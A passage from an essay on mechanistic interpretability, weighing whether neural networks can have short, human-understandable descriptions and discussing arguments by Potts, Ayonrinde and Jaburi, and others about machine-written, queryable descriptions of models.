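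Such a division would fail if the network had no general way of storing facts, or if exceptions affected every step of its reasoning. The division also doesn't specify how many exceptions to include. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* quotes Dmitry Vaintrob as saying that there is only "interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision". On this view, a network has no single shortest description, because the length depends on how much error the reader will accept.

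In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Christopher Potts, a linguist and AI researcher at Stanford, responds to the general claim that explanations must become uselessly complex as models become more complex. He mainly argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built, and that biologists haven't given up even though biology is difficult. This is a good reason to keep trying, but it doesn't answer the argument about length. Perfect access to a network makes experiments easier without shortening the description of the facts it has learned, and biologists don't have a short complete description of a cell. Potts also admits that interpretability doesn't yet have a clear success story in AI safety.

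Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a *Principle of Explanatory Optimism* in the same paper that quotes Vaintrob. The strong version is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of a suitable class of intelligent systems, and the weak version is that they can understand most of it. The principle would be false if models relied heavily on *alien concepts*, which affect their behaviour but which nobody could translate into human terms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi present the principle as a conjecture and give no arguments for it. They also leave the class of systems undefined, so researchers can't yet test the principle.

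The principle of explanatory optimism is about whether people can understand a description, not whether it is short. Every sentence in an encyclopedia may be clear even though nobody can remember them all. Ayonrinde and Jaburi allow people plenty of time, memory devices and other tools. Someone could therefore accept Lillicrap and Kording's argument that no compact description exists and still be an explanatory optimist.

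### Descriptions that machines write and people query

Machines could write a description too long for anyone to read, and people could query it, much as software engineers search a large program for the few files that affect a fault. At 30 words per neuron, labels for GPT-1 would total about 1.1 million words, roughly twice the length of *War and Peace*. AI agents already write and test such labels for much larger models.

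A useful description would also have to explain how the parts interact, which could make it far longer than the labels. Barez and colleagues point out that most circuit-discovery methods explain one generated token at a time. A 1,000-token answer would need 1,000 such explanations, plus an account of how earlier tokens influenced later ones.

People would also need a reason to trust a description they could not read. They could check samples of it by predicting what each part does and then running the network. They could also have a second machine write another description, though the two descriptions might differ for the reasons Mahale found, even if neither contained a mistake.

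Readers could answer some questions, such as what a certain neuron responds to, by looking up an entry. Finding out whether any prompt makes the model write insecure code would be much harder. The answer might depend on entries scattered throughout the description, and in the worst case the search could be as hard as the problems Adolfi and colleagues studied. A compact proof could let people verify the answer without reading the rest of the description, but so far researchers have produced such proofs only for toy models.
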